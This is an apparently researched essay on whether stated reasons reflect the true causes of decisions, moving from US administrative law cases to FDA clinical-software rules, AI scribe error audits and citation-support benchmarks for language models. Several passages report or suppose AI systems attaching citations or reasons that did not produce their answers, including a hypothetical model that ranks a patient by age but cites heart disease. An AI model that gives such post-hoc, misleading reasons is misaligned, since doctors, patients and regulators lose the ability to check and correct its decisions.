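Courts rarely let anyone question an official about the reasons for a decision, though this is the most direct way to learn them. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for livestock dealers at the Kansas City stockyards. The dealers got permission to question him under oath about how he had reached his decision, including how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned about this. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how she reached a judgment, and the Court thought that officials who decide cases deserve the same respect.

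Later decisions allow an exception if the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. Without that showing, a challenger can hold an agency to its stated reasons but cannot easily establish that they were not the real ones. An agency that writes down a lawful and plausible reason in time will normally be safe.

### The census citizenship question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were US citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. He also testified to Congress that he had acted "solely" on the department's December 2017 request, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

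A reader who checked this reason would have found little wrong with it. The request existed, the purpose was lawful, and citizenship data can be relevant to voting cases. A Supreme Court majority later held that the evidence before Ross supported his decision. In the terms used for AI citations, the reason passed the tests of existence and support.

The records showed that the Justice Department's request, which Ross had presented as the reason for his decision, was largely a result of it. Ross had begun looking into a citizenship question about a week after he took office in early 2017, and nothing from that time connected it with voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question but set out to find a rationale for it. According to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Department tried to get other agencies to ask for the data and eventually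 persuaded the Justice Department to do so. The first offices it approached dealt with immigration and had no role in enforcing the Voting Rights Act. Ross himself spoke to the attorney general before the request arrived.

New York, other states and several organisations had sued, and in June 2018 the government filed its official record of the decision, which fitted Ross's account. It soon added a memorandum in which Ross acknowledged that he had been considering the question since shortly after his appointment, and that he and his staff had asked whether the Justice Department would support it. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, then ordered the government to complete the record and allowed discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can obtain documents and testimony from the other. More than 12,000 further pages entered the record, including internal emails.

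In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this discovery was premature but ultimately justified. In its view, Furman should at first have required only a complete record, but the additional documents then gave good grounds for looking further. Ross never had to testify, because the Court had blocked his deposition. The challengers proved their point with dates, drafts and messages that other people had written before anyone sued, and the protection that *Morgan* gives to senior officials stayed largely intact.

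Chief Justice Roberts, joined on this point by the Court's four liberal justices, concluded that the evidence told "a story that does not match the explanation" Ross had given. He accepted that officials often have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones, and that a court may not reject a decision merely for that. But voting rights, the stated reason, seemed to have played almost no part in this decision, and Roberts called that reason contrived. In a passage quoted by The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019), he wrote that agencies must give reasons that courts and the public can scrutinise, and that accepting contrived ones would defeat the purpose of this requirement.

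Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy would now search for signs of bad faith.

The Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department, which could in principle have tried again to add the question with an honest explanation. But the ruling came on 27 June, and the government had told the justices that it needed to finalise the form by the end of that month, as SCOTUSblog reported. The administration gave up in July, and the 2020 census did not ask about citizenship.

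### When software makes or shapes the decision

In the census case, months of correspondence exposed the false reason. A model that scores an application in two seconds leaves no such correspondence. If the agency's software also writes the explanation, it can issue it with the decision. That would satisfy a rule about timing, but the explanation could still be unrelated to what caused the decision, just as a model can answer from memory and then add a citation it didn't rely on.

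Software is in one respect easier to investigate than an official, because an agency that has kept the model, its settings and the original input can change one item and run the case again. Nobody could rerun Wilbur Ross's decision this way. The case for shielding deliberations, that questioning makes officials less candid and takes up their time, also carries little weight for software. An agency can still defeat such an investigation by failing to keep the necessary records, or by buying a system it has no right to inspect.

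The second problem arose in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The Houston school district rated its teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which estimate how much better or worse a teacher's pupils did in tests than a statistical model predicted from their earlier results. A private software company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its formulas and code secret. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts.

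The teachers knew that their scores were the reason for these decisions, but they could not check whether the scores were right. They did not have the data and code needed to recalculate them, and their expert could not reproduce them with the limited access he received. The district also would not simply correct a mistake, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's scores.

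A federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their claim to trial. The US Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes away a job that someone has a legal right to, and a teacher who cannot check a score has no real way to show that it is wrong. The same judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the district could rationally believe that they would help it improve teaching. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not verify.

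People who lose a US visa may know much less than the Houston teachers did. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups and revoking the visas of those it identified. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites press reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government at first cited the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 to explain them, and later mentioned only a criminal-records check, without details. It did not show the students the evidence or explain what part the AI tool had played.

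Changing explanations are a warning sign, but they do not prove that any explanation was false. Different students may have lost their visas on different grounds, and the reports do not establish how many of the 1,400 cases involved the AI tool. To find out, an investigator would need dated records showing which of each student's posts the tool flagged and when, who looked at the result, and when someone ran the criminal-records check. If an officer ran the check only because the tool had flagged a student's posts, a notice that mentions only the check would omit the reason the government first looked at her. She could then show that an old traffic charge was trivial without learning that she needed to defend her posts.

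### Whether the true cause matters

Some philosophers and lawyers think searching for the true cause of a decision is a mistake, at least for complex models. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call the usual explanation tools "insincere-by-design". The tools are supposed to give the actual reasons for a decision, but they produce an account constructed afterwards, which may have nothing to do with how the model decided. Babic and Cohen recommend using models simple enough to understand directly, such as short decision trees, and accepting that these will sometimes be less accurate.

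Simple models often cannot handle text, images or long medical records, so Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose an alternative for those cases in *Justifiability and AI*. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favor of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he thinks he may have an infection and knows that the blood service will test for it. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

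Explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP are meant to supply the model's equivalent of a motivating reason, but Babic and colleagues think they usually fail. LIME's simple formula matches the model only around a single case, so the formula offered to explain one applicant's refusal would be wrong for another applicant. Babic and colleagues would instead have the people responsible for a system give normative reasons. If an algorithm places a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney, he should hear how his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of life compare with other patients', and whether the queue as a whole respects commitments such as ignoring race. His place is unjustified if nobody can defend it in those terms, even if someone can explain the calculation well.

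Their main analogy comes from the courts. An appeals judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and does not try to discover what really moved her, which even she may not know. People also trust paracetamol because trials and regulators have tested it, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. A fully transparent system can also be a bad one. If an algorithm openly gave patients with red sports cars a lower chance of receiving an organ, people who understood it would trust it less.

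Pamuk makes a related proposal from democratic theory. She objects even to accurate statements of what would have changed a decision, the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested for credit scores. Suppose the State Department told a student that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted two phrases from her posts. Other students would learn which phrases to avoid, and the government would gain power over what they say without having to defend the policy. Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system: how they defined support for terrorism, whose speech they used to train the tool, which nationalities it affects most, and how many wrongful revocations they would accept to catch one real sympathiser.

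Her best example is the formula the British government used to assign A-level grades, which decide university places, after cancelling the 2020 exams. The formula used each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Nearly 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. Telling one of these students that a higher rank would have raised her grade would have been useless. When the government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and match previous years' results, the public could see which choices had harmed whom. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant lost their posts. But Pamuk points out that this was an ordinary formula, not machine learning. People could connect the government's choices to the results because they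 could find out how the formula worked.

A sound justification can hide a forbidden cause. Suppose a city may, but need not, refuse a street-trading licence to anyone whose safety plan is incomplete. Two hundred applicants have incomplete plans, and half of them were born abroad. The city's model recommends refusing 60 of the 100 born abroad and 20 of the 100 born locally. An official adopts every recommendation and cites the incomplete plan each time. All 80 refusals have a true and lawful justification, so an appeals officer who reads them one by one will find nothing wrong.

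Babic and colleagues have an answer to this, because they would also examine the pattern of outcomes, and a refusal rate of 60% against 20% calls for a defense. The city might reply that the foreign-born applicants' plans had more serious gaps. Someone would have to investigate the cause to find out whether that is true, for example by changing the place of birth in the 60 files and running the model again. If 40 of the refusals become approvals, place of birth was decisive in those 40 cases. If none do, the city's reply becomes more credible, though the model may still have inferred applicants' origins from their names or their English.

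The paper's discussion leads to the same point. In its hypothetical example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The paper treats the policy as acceptable if the white patients really are sicker, but as doubtful if staff are failing to recognise illness in Black patients, so the justification depends on why the imbalance arose. The paper also concedes in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals judge, however good the trial judge's written reasons were.

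The census case is a problem for the analogy with appeals courts too. Ross gave a lawful reason, and a majority of the justices thought the evidence supported his choice. He lost because that reason was not why he made the choice. Defenders of justification can fairly reply that such rulings are rare, and that courts do not normally demand a full account of what caused a decision. They are right that such an account would add little for many decisions. If a hospital's rule is to treat the sickest patient first and the records show that it did, the other patients have little to gain from an analysis of the software.

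However, where the law forbids a particular cause, such as race, a bribe or, in many settings, a political opinion, the written justification is the least likely place to find it. Justifying a decision and showing what caused it also require different records. A city that keeps only its 80 letters of refusal can defend every one of them, but nobody will be able to change the place of birth and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

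## Clinical software whose basis a doctor can check

Clinical software shows a doctor its reasons while the doctor can still reject its recommendation, whereas lenders and public agencies usually give their reasons after they have decided. US law gives developers a commercial motive to show those reasons, because software may escape regulation as a medical device if a doctor can check its recommendations.

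### The fourth criterion

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much of the software that helps diagnose or treat patients. Many devices need FDA clearance or approval before sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria for this exemption.

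First, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart trace. Second, it must work with medical information, such as laboratory results and clinical guidelines. Third, it must support a health professional, not a patient. Fourth, the developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. A product has to meet all four criteria, so a tool that analyses CT scans remains a device however clearly it shows the basis for its recommendations.

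The FDA recommends that developers provide the information in the table below, but the guidance is not binding, and they may satisfy the fourth criterion in other ways. The right-hand column comes from the FDA's example of software that lists treatment options for end-stage renal disease, in which the kidneys have almost stopped working.

| What the developer should provide | Kidney-disease example |
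|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | The decision is not urgent, and the user has the time and training to understand the guidelines |
| Inputs | Diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record, with requirements for data quality |
| Logic, data and validation | A plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, and the names of the guidelines it applies |
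| Facts about this patient | How her details match the guidelines' criteria for each treatment |
| What is unknown | Whether any expected information was missing from her record |

With this information, a doctor could notice that the software had used an old laboratory result, or that the studies behind a guideline included few patients like hers. The FDA also wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available, so that they don't overload the doctor.

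One of the FDA's other examples fails the fourth criterion even though the doctor has plenty of time. The software reads a patient's record, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. But the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it considered, what "the key variables that influenced the recommendations" were, or whether the developer tested it on separate cases and a suitable mix of patients. The FDA would therefore regulate this software as a device.

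### Decisions with no time for review

In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. A sepsis or stroke alarm is therefore a device, even if it displays every laboratory value it used.

The FDA bases this partly on automation bias, which it defines as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice, which the FDA calls an error of commission, or fail to act because the software did not prompt her, which it calls an error of omission. The agency expects the bias to grow when doctors have too little time to consider other information.

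In its 2022 guidance, the FDA excluded urgent decisions under the third criterion, which covers recommendations to professionals. Critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. The law firm Covington notes that the agency has since moved the exclusion to the fourth criterion without changing its overall approach, and still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

The new place makes more sense, since a doctor cannot carry out a review without time to read the explanation. But the same argument applies to much of ordinary medicine. A family doctor with ten minutes for an appointment may have no more time to read a guideline than a colleague in an emergency department. In the kidney example, the FDA assumes that the professional will have enough time. It suggests that some developers may need to test whether their software is usable, but it does not ask them to measure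 how often doctors carry out the review.

### A basis that nobody has to test

The FDA also does not ask developers to show that the displayed basis produced the recommendation. Its complaint about the mammography software comes close to asking for this, because a variable that "influenced" a recommendation is a cause of it. But a developer could respond by adding a list of key variables, and the guidance contains no test of whether those variables influenced the recommendation. The validation studies it asks for measure how well the software performs across many patients, so they can show that its recommendations are usually good but not what any one recommendation depended on.

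This matters little for software that applies written rules. If the kidney software checks a patient against a guideline's rules and displays each result, the doctor sees the calculation itself. A language model can instead produce a recommendation and then find a guideline passage that fits it. Covington points out that the FDA has not directly addressed how products built on generative AI could meet the criteria.

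Suppose a language model ranks treatments for a 71-year-old woman with kidney failure and puts a transplant last because of her age, but cites a guideline's warning about severe heart disease. Her doctor knows that surgery has since corrected the heart problem, so she updates the record and runs the software again. The transplant is still last, and the model now cites the patient's history of surgery. The doctor could have rejected the ranking at once if she had known it was based on age, but both reasons she was shown concerned the patient's heart.

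Babic, Cohen and Savulescu hold that good reasons can justify a decision whatever happened inside the model. That view works well when the doctor can assess every option herself, but less well when she uses the software to decide which options to look at, because a false reason can then lead her to overlook a good treatment.

### How often the sources support the answer

Even the easier requirement, that a displayed source support the statement next to it, is hard to meet. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on 222 artificial clinical questions. The answers were in four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and a retrieval system gave every model the same relevant sections. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim, so that a doctor could check the claim without opening the guideline.

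The researchers split each answer into sentences and kept those that made a checkable clinical claim. They checked whether each claim had a quotation and whether the quotation appeared in the cited section. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged whether the quotation supported every point of the claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the model's verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The two researchers' agreement with the model was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as their agreement with each other (0.85).

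The table shows eight of the 14 models. All figures are percentages of the model's claims.

| Model | Had a genuine quotation | Fully supported by its quotation | Fully supported after a search of the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
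| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most of the larger models quoted accurately but left part of the claim unsupported. Claude Opus 5, for instance, advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation confirmed the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth-week start. A hurried doctor who saw a genuine quotation about aspirin in pregnancy might well not notice that the timing was missing.

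When a claim was only partly supported because it added something beyond the quoted text, the researchers searched the sections the model had read for the missing evidence. They usually found it, as the last column shows. They hypothesized that the models write their answers from the guidelines but quote too little. That may be right, but the search cannot establish it, because a model could also have learned during training when to start aspirin.

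The test also favored the models, because every question had an answer in the guidelines. The figures measure only whether sources support the claims, so a claim that repeats an outdated guideline can pass. However, most of the models improved somewhat when the researchers explicitly told them to support every point, so a developer could close part of the gap with better instructions.

Models do much worse when they have no documents to quote. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) asked models about rare diseases of the nerves and muscles, then checked every article they cited against PubMed, the main database of medical research. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 citations when told to include them. Only 15.3% were relevant, 78.9% were real articles on other subjects, and 5.9% did not exist. Checking only that each article exists would have passed 94% of these citations.

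The best-known audit of this kind is SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. It uses a language model to judge whether the cited web pages support the medical statements in a model's answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that half or more of the answers lacked full support. Writing for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI about an early version, the researchers reported that 30% of individual statements from GPT-4 with retrieval were unsupported, and that nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

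These two figures suggest that the unsupported statements came in clusters. If each statement had a 30% chance of lacking support, independent of the others, an answer with only two statements would have contained at least one unsupported statement 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²), and longer answers more often. So a doctor who finds one unsupported statement has good reason to distrust the rest of that answer. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for the newer models, because SourceCheckup looked for support anywhere in the cited web page, while Zhang and colleagues required a short quotation to support the statement by itself.

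### Notes linked to the conversation

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note from it. Some products let the doctor trace the draft back to the recording. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* describes a version in which the doctor highlights any text in the note and the software highlights the matching passage of the transcript. She can then play the original audio.

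Such a tool may not have to satisfy the FDA's fourth criterion. According to Covington, the agency has previously signalled that software that helps with clinical documentation is administrative support, although it is unclear how far this extends.

A link from a note to a transcript can mean different things depending on how the developer built it, even though a doctor who clicks on it would see the same thing. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, a test of models that answer patients' questions from their hospital notes, compared three designs. In the first, the model writes the answer and the citations together. In the second, it writes the answer and adds citations later, so the citations are post-rationalized, though they may still point to the sentences the model used. In the third, it receives only a chosen set of sentences and has to answer from those, so the cited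 sentences are at least the only part of the record it could have used.

Links help readers catch statements that the scribe invented. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, using recorded or scripted material without real patients. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said she would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note contained an examination section describing a rash. In these notes, the scribes had rewritten history from the conversation as examination findings. Anyone who traced such a section back to the transcript would have found that conversation but no examination.

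Overall, 31.3% of the 565 notes had at least one verified error. Claude Opus 5 proposed thousands of possible errors, then the same model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each tried to refute the important ones. The scribes received no patient records, and some invented names or dates that a hospital system would normally fill in. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8%.

The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues re-examined a fifth of the notes, they confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under more lenient ones. Between 28% and 97% of those notes contained an error, depending on the standard. The strict figure is probably too low, because a doctor on the research team reviewed nine important possible errors that the strict process had rejected and considered all nine real. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*,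 a review of scribe technology, cites another study in which 70% of draft notes contained an error, and the choice of standard could easily explain the difference.

A doctor cannot use links to find what the scribe left out. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note omits it, the doctor has no sentence to highlight. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues verified, and between 54% and 86% in four earlier audits. To find one, the doctor has to remember the conversation or go through the transcript, which is the work the scribe was meant to save her.

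Clicking a link would also fail to reveal some false statements. Two of the scribes recorded a treatment as given although the doctor had explicitly taken it back. A link from that sentence could lead to the moment when she first mentioned the treatment, which would appear to confirm the note unless she kept listening until the point where she withdrew it.

Developers can also have software compare the note with the transcript before the doctor sees it. Abridge reported that its own checker caught 97% of invented statements in an internal test, against 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to HIT Consultant, a health technology news site. The company still considers the doctor's review essential. The 97% covers only invented statements, so it doesn't measure how many omissions the checker would find.

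### Whether doctors open the links

A law or product that relies on doctors to check the evidence works only if they open it. Good figures on how often they do are hard to find, though the software could easily record every click.

Duke University's health system has a tool, Scout, that answers questions about a patient's record and attaches a citation to each claim, which opens the note or result behind it. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks in eleven months. In an earlier randomised trial, Scout cut task time by 37.6%, and a manual review of 187 of its claims found nothing fabricated.

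During the rollout, staff found two defects that show what a reviewer has to look for. One was that, in rare cases, evidence retrieval could fail partway through, which might have let Scout answer with no supporting evidence. Scout's only check for evidence ran too early to catch this, so Duke moved it to just before the final answer. An attentive user could have noticed that such an answer had no sources.

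The other defect was harder to see. When drafting discharge summaries, the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. A doctor who opened the citation would have found a genuine note about the right drug, but would have had to redo the sum to notice the error. The team found the problem before any such summary entered a patient's chart, and told Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose.

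Reviewing also takes some of the time that the software saves. In a survey of 100 early Scout users, respondents reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient. They save that time partly by not reading the whole record, so each citation they open reduces the saving. Duke nevertheless depends on this review for most saved prompts. Of the 752 prompts that its staff had saved and used, two had completed approval for the whole health system. Anyone using a personal prompt has to validate the output each time.

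*When patrons "click" with the library's literature searches* describes a library that tracked the links in literature searches its librarians had prepared for patrons. Although the patrons had asked for the literature, they opened only 10% of the links to scholarly articles and 38% of those to UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. This is a loose comparison, since no AI took part and a patron may have needed only a few of the articles on a long list.

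When doctors do check an AI's answer, they may not be checking whether the evidence supports it. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, which interviewed doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, one Dutch doctor described using gut feeling to decide whether an answer looked right. Another preferred the search tool Perplexity because it shows its sources. Recognising a reputable source is quick and helpful, but the aspirin quotation also came from a reputable guideline. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, in which expert physicians rated answers to difficult medical questions, found no correlation between their satisfaction and the measured quality of the citations. It concluded that health systems should not rely on physicians to validate such answers. Experiments that measure whether people catch an AI's mistakes give more direct evidence.

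### Refusals of medical cover

Patients face the same problem when an insurer uses software to help decide whether to pay for their treatment. A federal Labor Department regulation that long predates current AI tools requires an employer health plan that refuses a claim to give the specific reason and the plan provision behind it. If the plan considers the treatment medically unnecessary, it must explain the clinical judgement or offer to do so for free. It must also disclose any internal rule or guideline that it "relied upon", or offer a copy.

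Like the American credit rule, this regulation requires decision-makers to disclose what they actually used. But it has no special provision for software, and a plan can comply without mentioning that an algorithm recommended the refusal. If a reviewer accepts the recommendation and then finds a guideline that supports it, the notice will name the guideline.

States have recently passed laws on the software itself, most of which concern who makes the decision. *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026), by the news outlet PYMNTS, reports that legislatures increasingly let insurers use AI to process requests but forbid it to make the final decision on medical necessity without meaningful human oversight. Iowa has permitted AI in prior authorisation, the advance approval some treatments need, since July 2026. Georgia's Senate Bill 444, which takes effect on 1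 January 2027, lets AI take part in decisions, but an insurer may not issue a refusal through AI until a qualified person has reviewed the case with a clinical peer. The AI cannot override the peer's judgement.

Georgia does not require insurers to tell patients or doctors that they used AI, so a patient may receive a letter with a clinical reason and a reviewer's name and not know to ask what the software recommended or why. The patient's main protection is the reviewer's independence, which depends on whether the reviewer studied the medical record or mostly read the software's summary of it.

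California went further with Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. It reserves refusals on medical grounds for licensed professionals. It also requires the software to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and bars it from basing its output solely on data about a group of patients.

A regulator cannot enforce that rule by reading refusal letters. Suppose an insurer's model recommends ending a patient's stay in a rehabilitation clinic after 16 days, quoting a therapist's note that she has stopped improving. Sixteen days is also the average stay for similar patients. The regulator could have the insurer replace the note with one that describes steady progress, make the rest of the record consistent with it, and run the model again. If the answer is still 16 days, the recommendation did not depend on the therapist's note, and the regulator has reason to suspect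 it was based on the average.

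## Auditing whether cited sources support the answer

A reader can open a cited source and check whether it supports the statement. Since 2023 researchers have done this for thousands of answers, at first by hand and now mostly with other language models. These audits show whether a source supports a statement, but not whether the system used that source.

### The "according to" test

Most of the audits rest on a standard that Google researchers proposed before chatbots became popular. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, [statement]."

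In their example, the source is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph doesn't mention his age, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so the statement passes.

A chatbot would more likely write "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check without context. Evaluators therefore first use the conversation to work out who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to, then apply the test to the completed statement.

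People can disagree about how much background knowledge a reader may add to a source when judging whether it supports a statement. In another of the paper's examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement says that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy and has to assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

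The standard deliberately excludes source quality, so a statement copied from a false web page passes. A true statement still fails if it has the wrong link. Rashkin and colleagues expected others to measure source quality separately, but few have. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no benchmark that checks the claim, the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source together.

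### Citation recall and citation precision

To score a whole answer, researchers need rules for statements with several citations or none. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a widely used set of rules in a benchmark called ALCE. It has two measures:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements

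citation precision = citations that contribute to supporting their statement ÷ all citations

ALCE treats each sentence as a statement. A judge, φ, reads some text and a statement, and returns 1 if the text supports the whole statement and 0 if it does not. A statement s counts towards recall if it has at least one citation and

φ(all passages cited for s, s) = 1

A citation c counts towards precision if its statement passes that test and c is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations can do so without it:

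φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages cited for s, s) = 1

Unlike in ablation, the passage disappears only from what the judge reads, and the system that wrote the answer never runs again.

Suppose someone asks a search assistant about a closed bridge and gets four sentences with five citations, A to E.

| Sentence | Citations | Content of the sources |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks. | A, B | A gives the month. B gives the reason. |
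| The council is paying £4 million for repairs. | C, D | C confirms the whole sentence. D is a history of the bridge. |
| The bridge will reopen to cars and lorries in June. | E | E confirms June, but only for cars. |
| Buses are following a diversion until then. | None | |

The first sentence passes because A and B together support it, and the second passes because C supports it. The third fails because it goes beyond its source, and the fourth fails because it has no source. Recall is therefore 2 ÷ 4 = 50%.

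A, B and C count towards precision. The first sentence would lose its support if either A or B were removed. D does not count because it adds nothing to C, and E does not because its sentence failed. Precision is therefore 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. A lorry driver could not tell from either figure that the one sentence she needs goes beyond its source.

ALCE checks citations with an entailment model, a language model trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the second follows from the first. More recent audits usually give the source and the statement to a general-purpose model such as GPT-5 and ask whether the source supports the statement.

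Gao and colleagues also tried adding citations after the answers were written. ChatGPT answered ambiguous factual questions from memory, and then software found the best-matching Wikipedia passage for each sentence. The answers were almost as accurate as when ChatGPT had five passages to read (38.3% against 40.4% of the expected short answers), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. These post-rationalized citations scored lower only because the software often failed to find a passage that fitted. A better search would have raised the score without changing how the model reached its answers.

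### Four search engines in 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang carried out the first large audit of commercial products in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). They put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four paid human judges read the answers and the cited pages.

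On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). The raters had first scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how helpful and informative it seemed.

| System | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
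| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat accounts for much of the low average recall. The other three systems average 65%. Yet raters found YouChat's answers the most useful and Bing Chat's the least useful, even though Bing Chat had the most accurate citations. The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96.

Liu and colleagues think the reason is copying. One exam question asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing Chat closely paraphrased web pages about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate, but its answer didn't address the question. A system that strays further from its sources can write a more relevant answer, but the sources will support less of it.

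The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from the averages of only four products, and it doesn't show that the more useful answers from any one product had worse citations. But the raters clearly didn't notice YouChat's missing support on first impression, and a user who never opens a link has only a first impression to judge by.

### Deep-research systems in 2025 and 2026

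Newer products, often called deep research, can search the web dozens of times and write a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search and deep-research systems on 303 questions, with results as of August 2025. GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement, giving about 80,000 verdicts.

Their citation accuracy is close to ALCE's precision. They also counted the relevant statements that none of the system's listed sources supported, whether or not the system had cited those sources for the statement.

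| System | Citation accuracy | Statements without support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, so one of its two figures is wrong. Perplexity's row is also hard to explain. An accurate citation supports its statement, and 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support. Perhaps most of the accurate citations belonged to statements the judge had classed as irrelevant to the question. The gap between GPT-5 deep research and the rest is large enough to remain despite such problems, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

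*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a later audit from the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. It separately checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the statement, and whether it supported the facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. Support for the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 54%, so a later model does not necessarily cite better.

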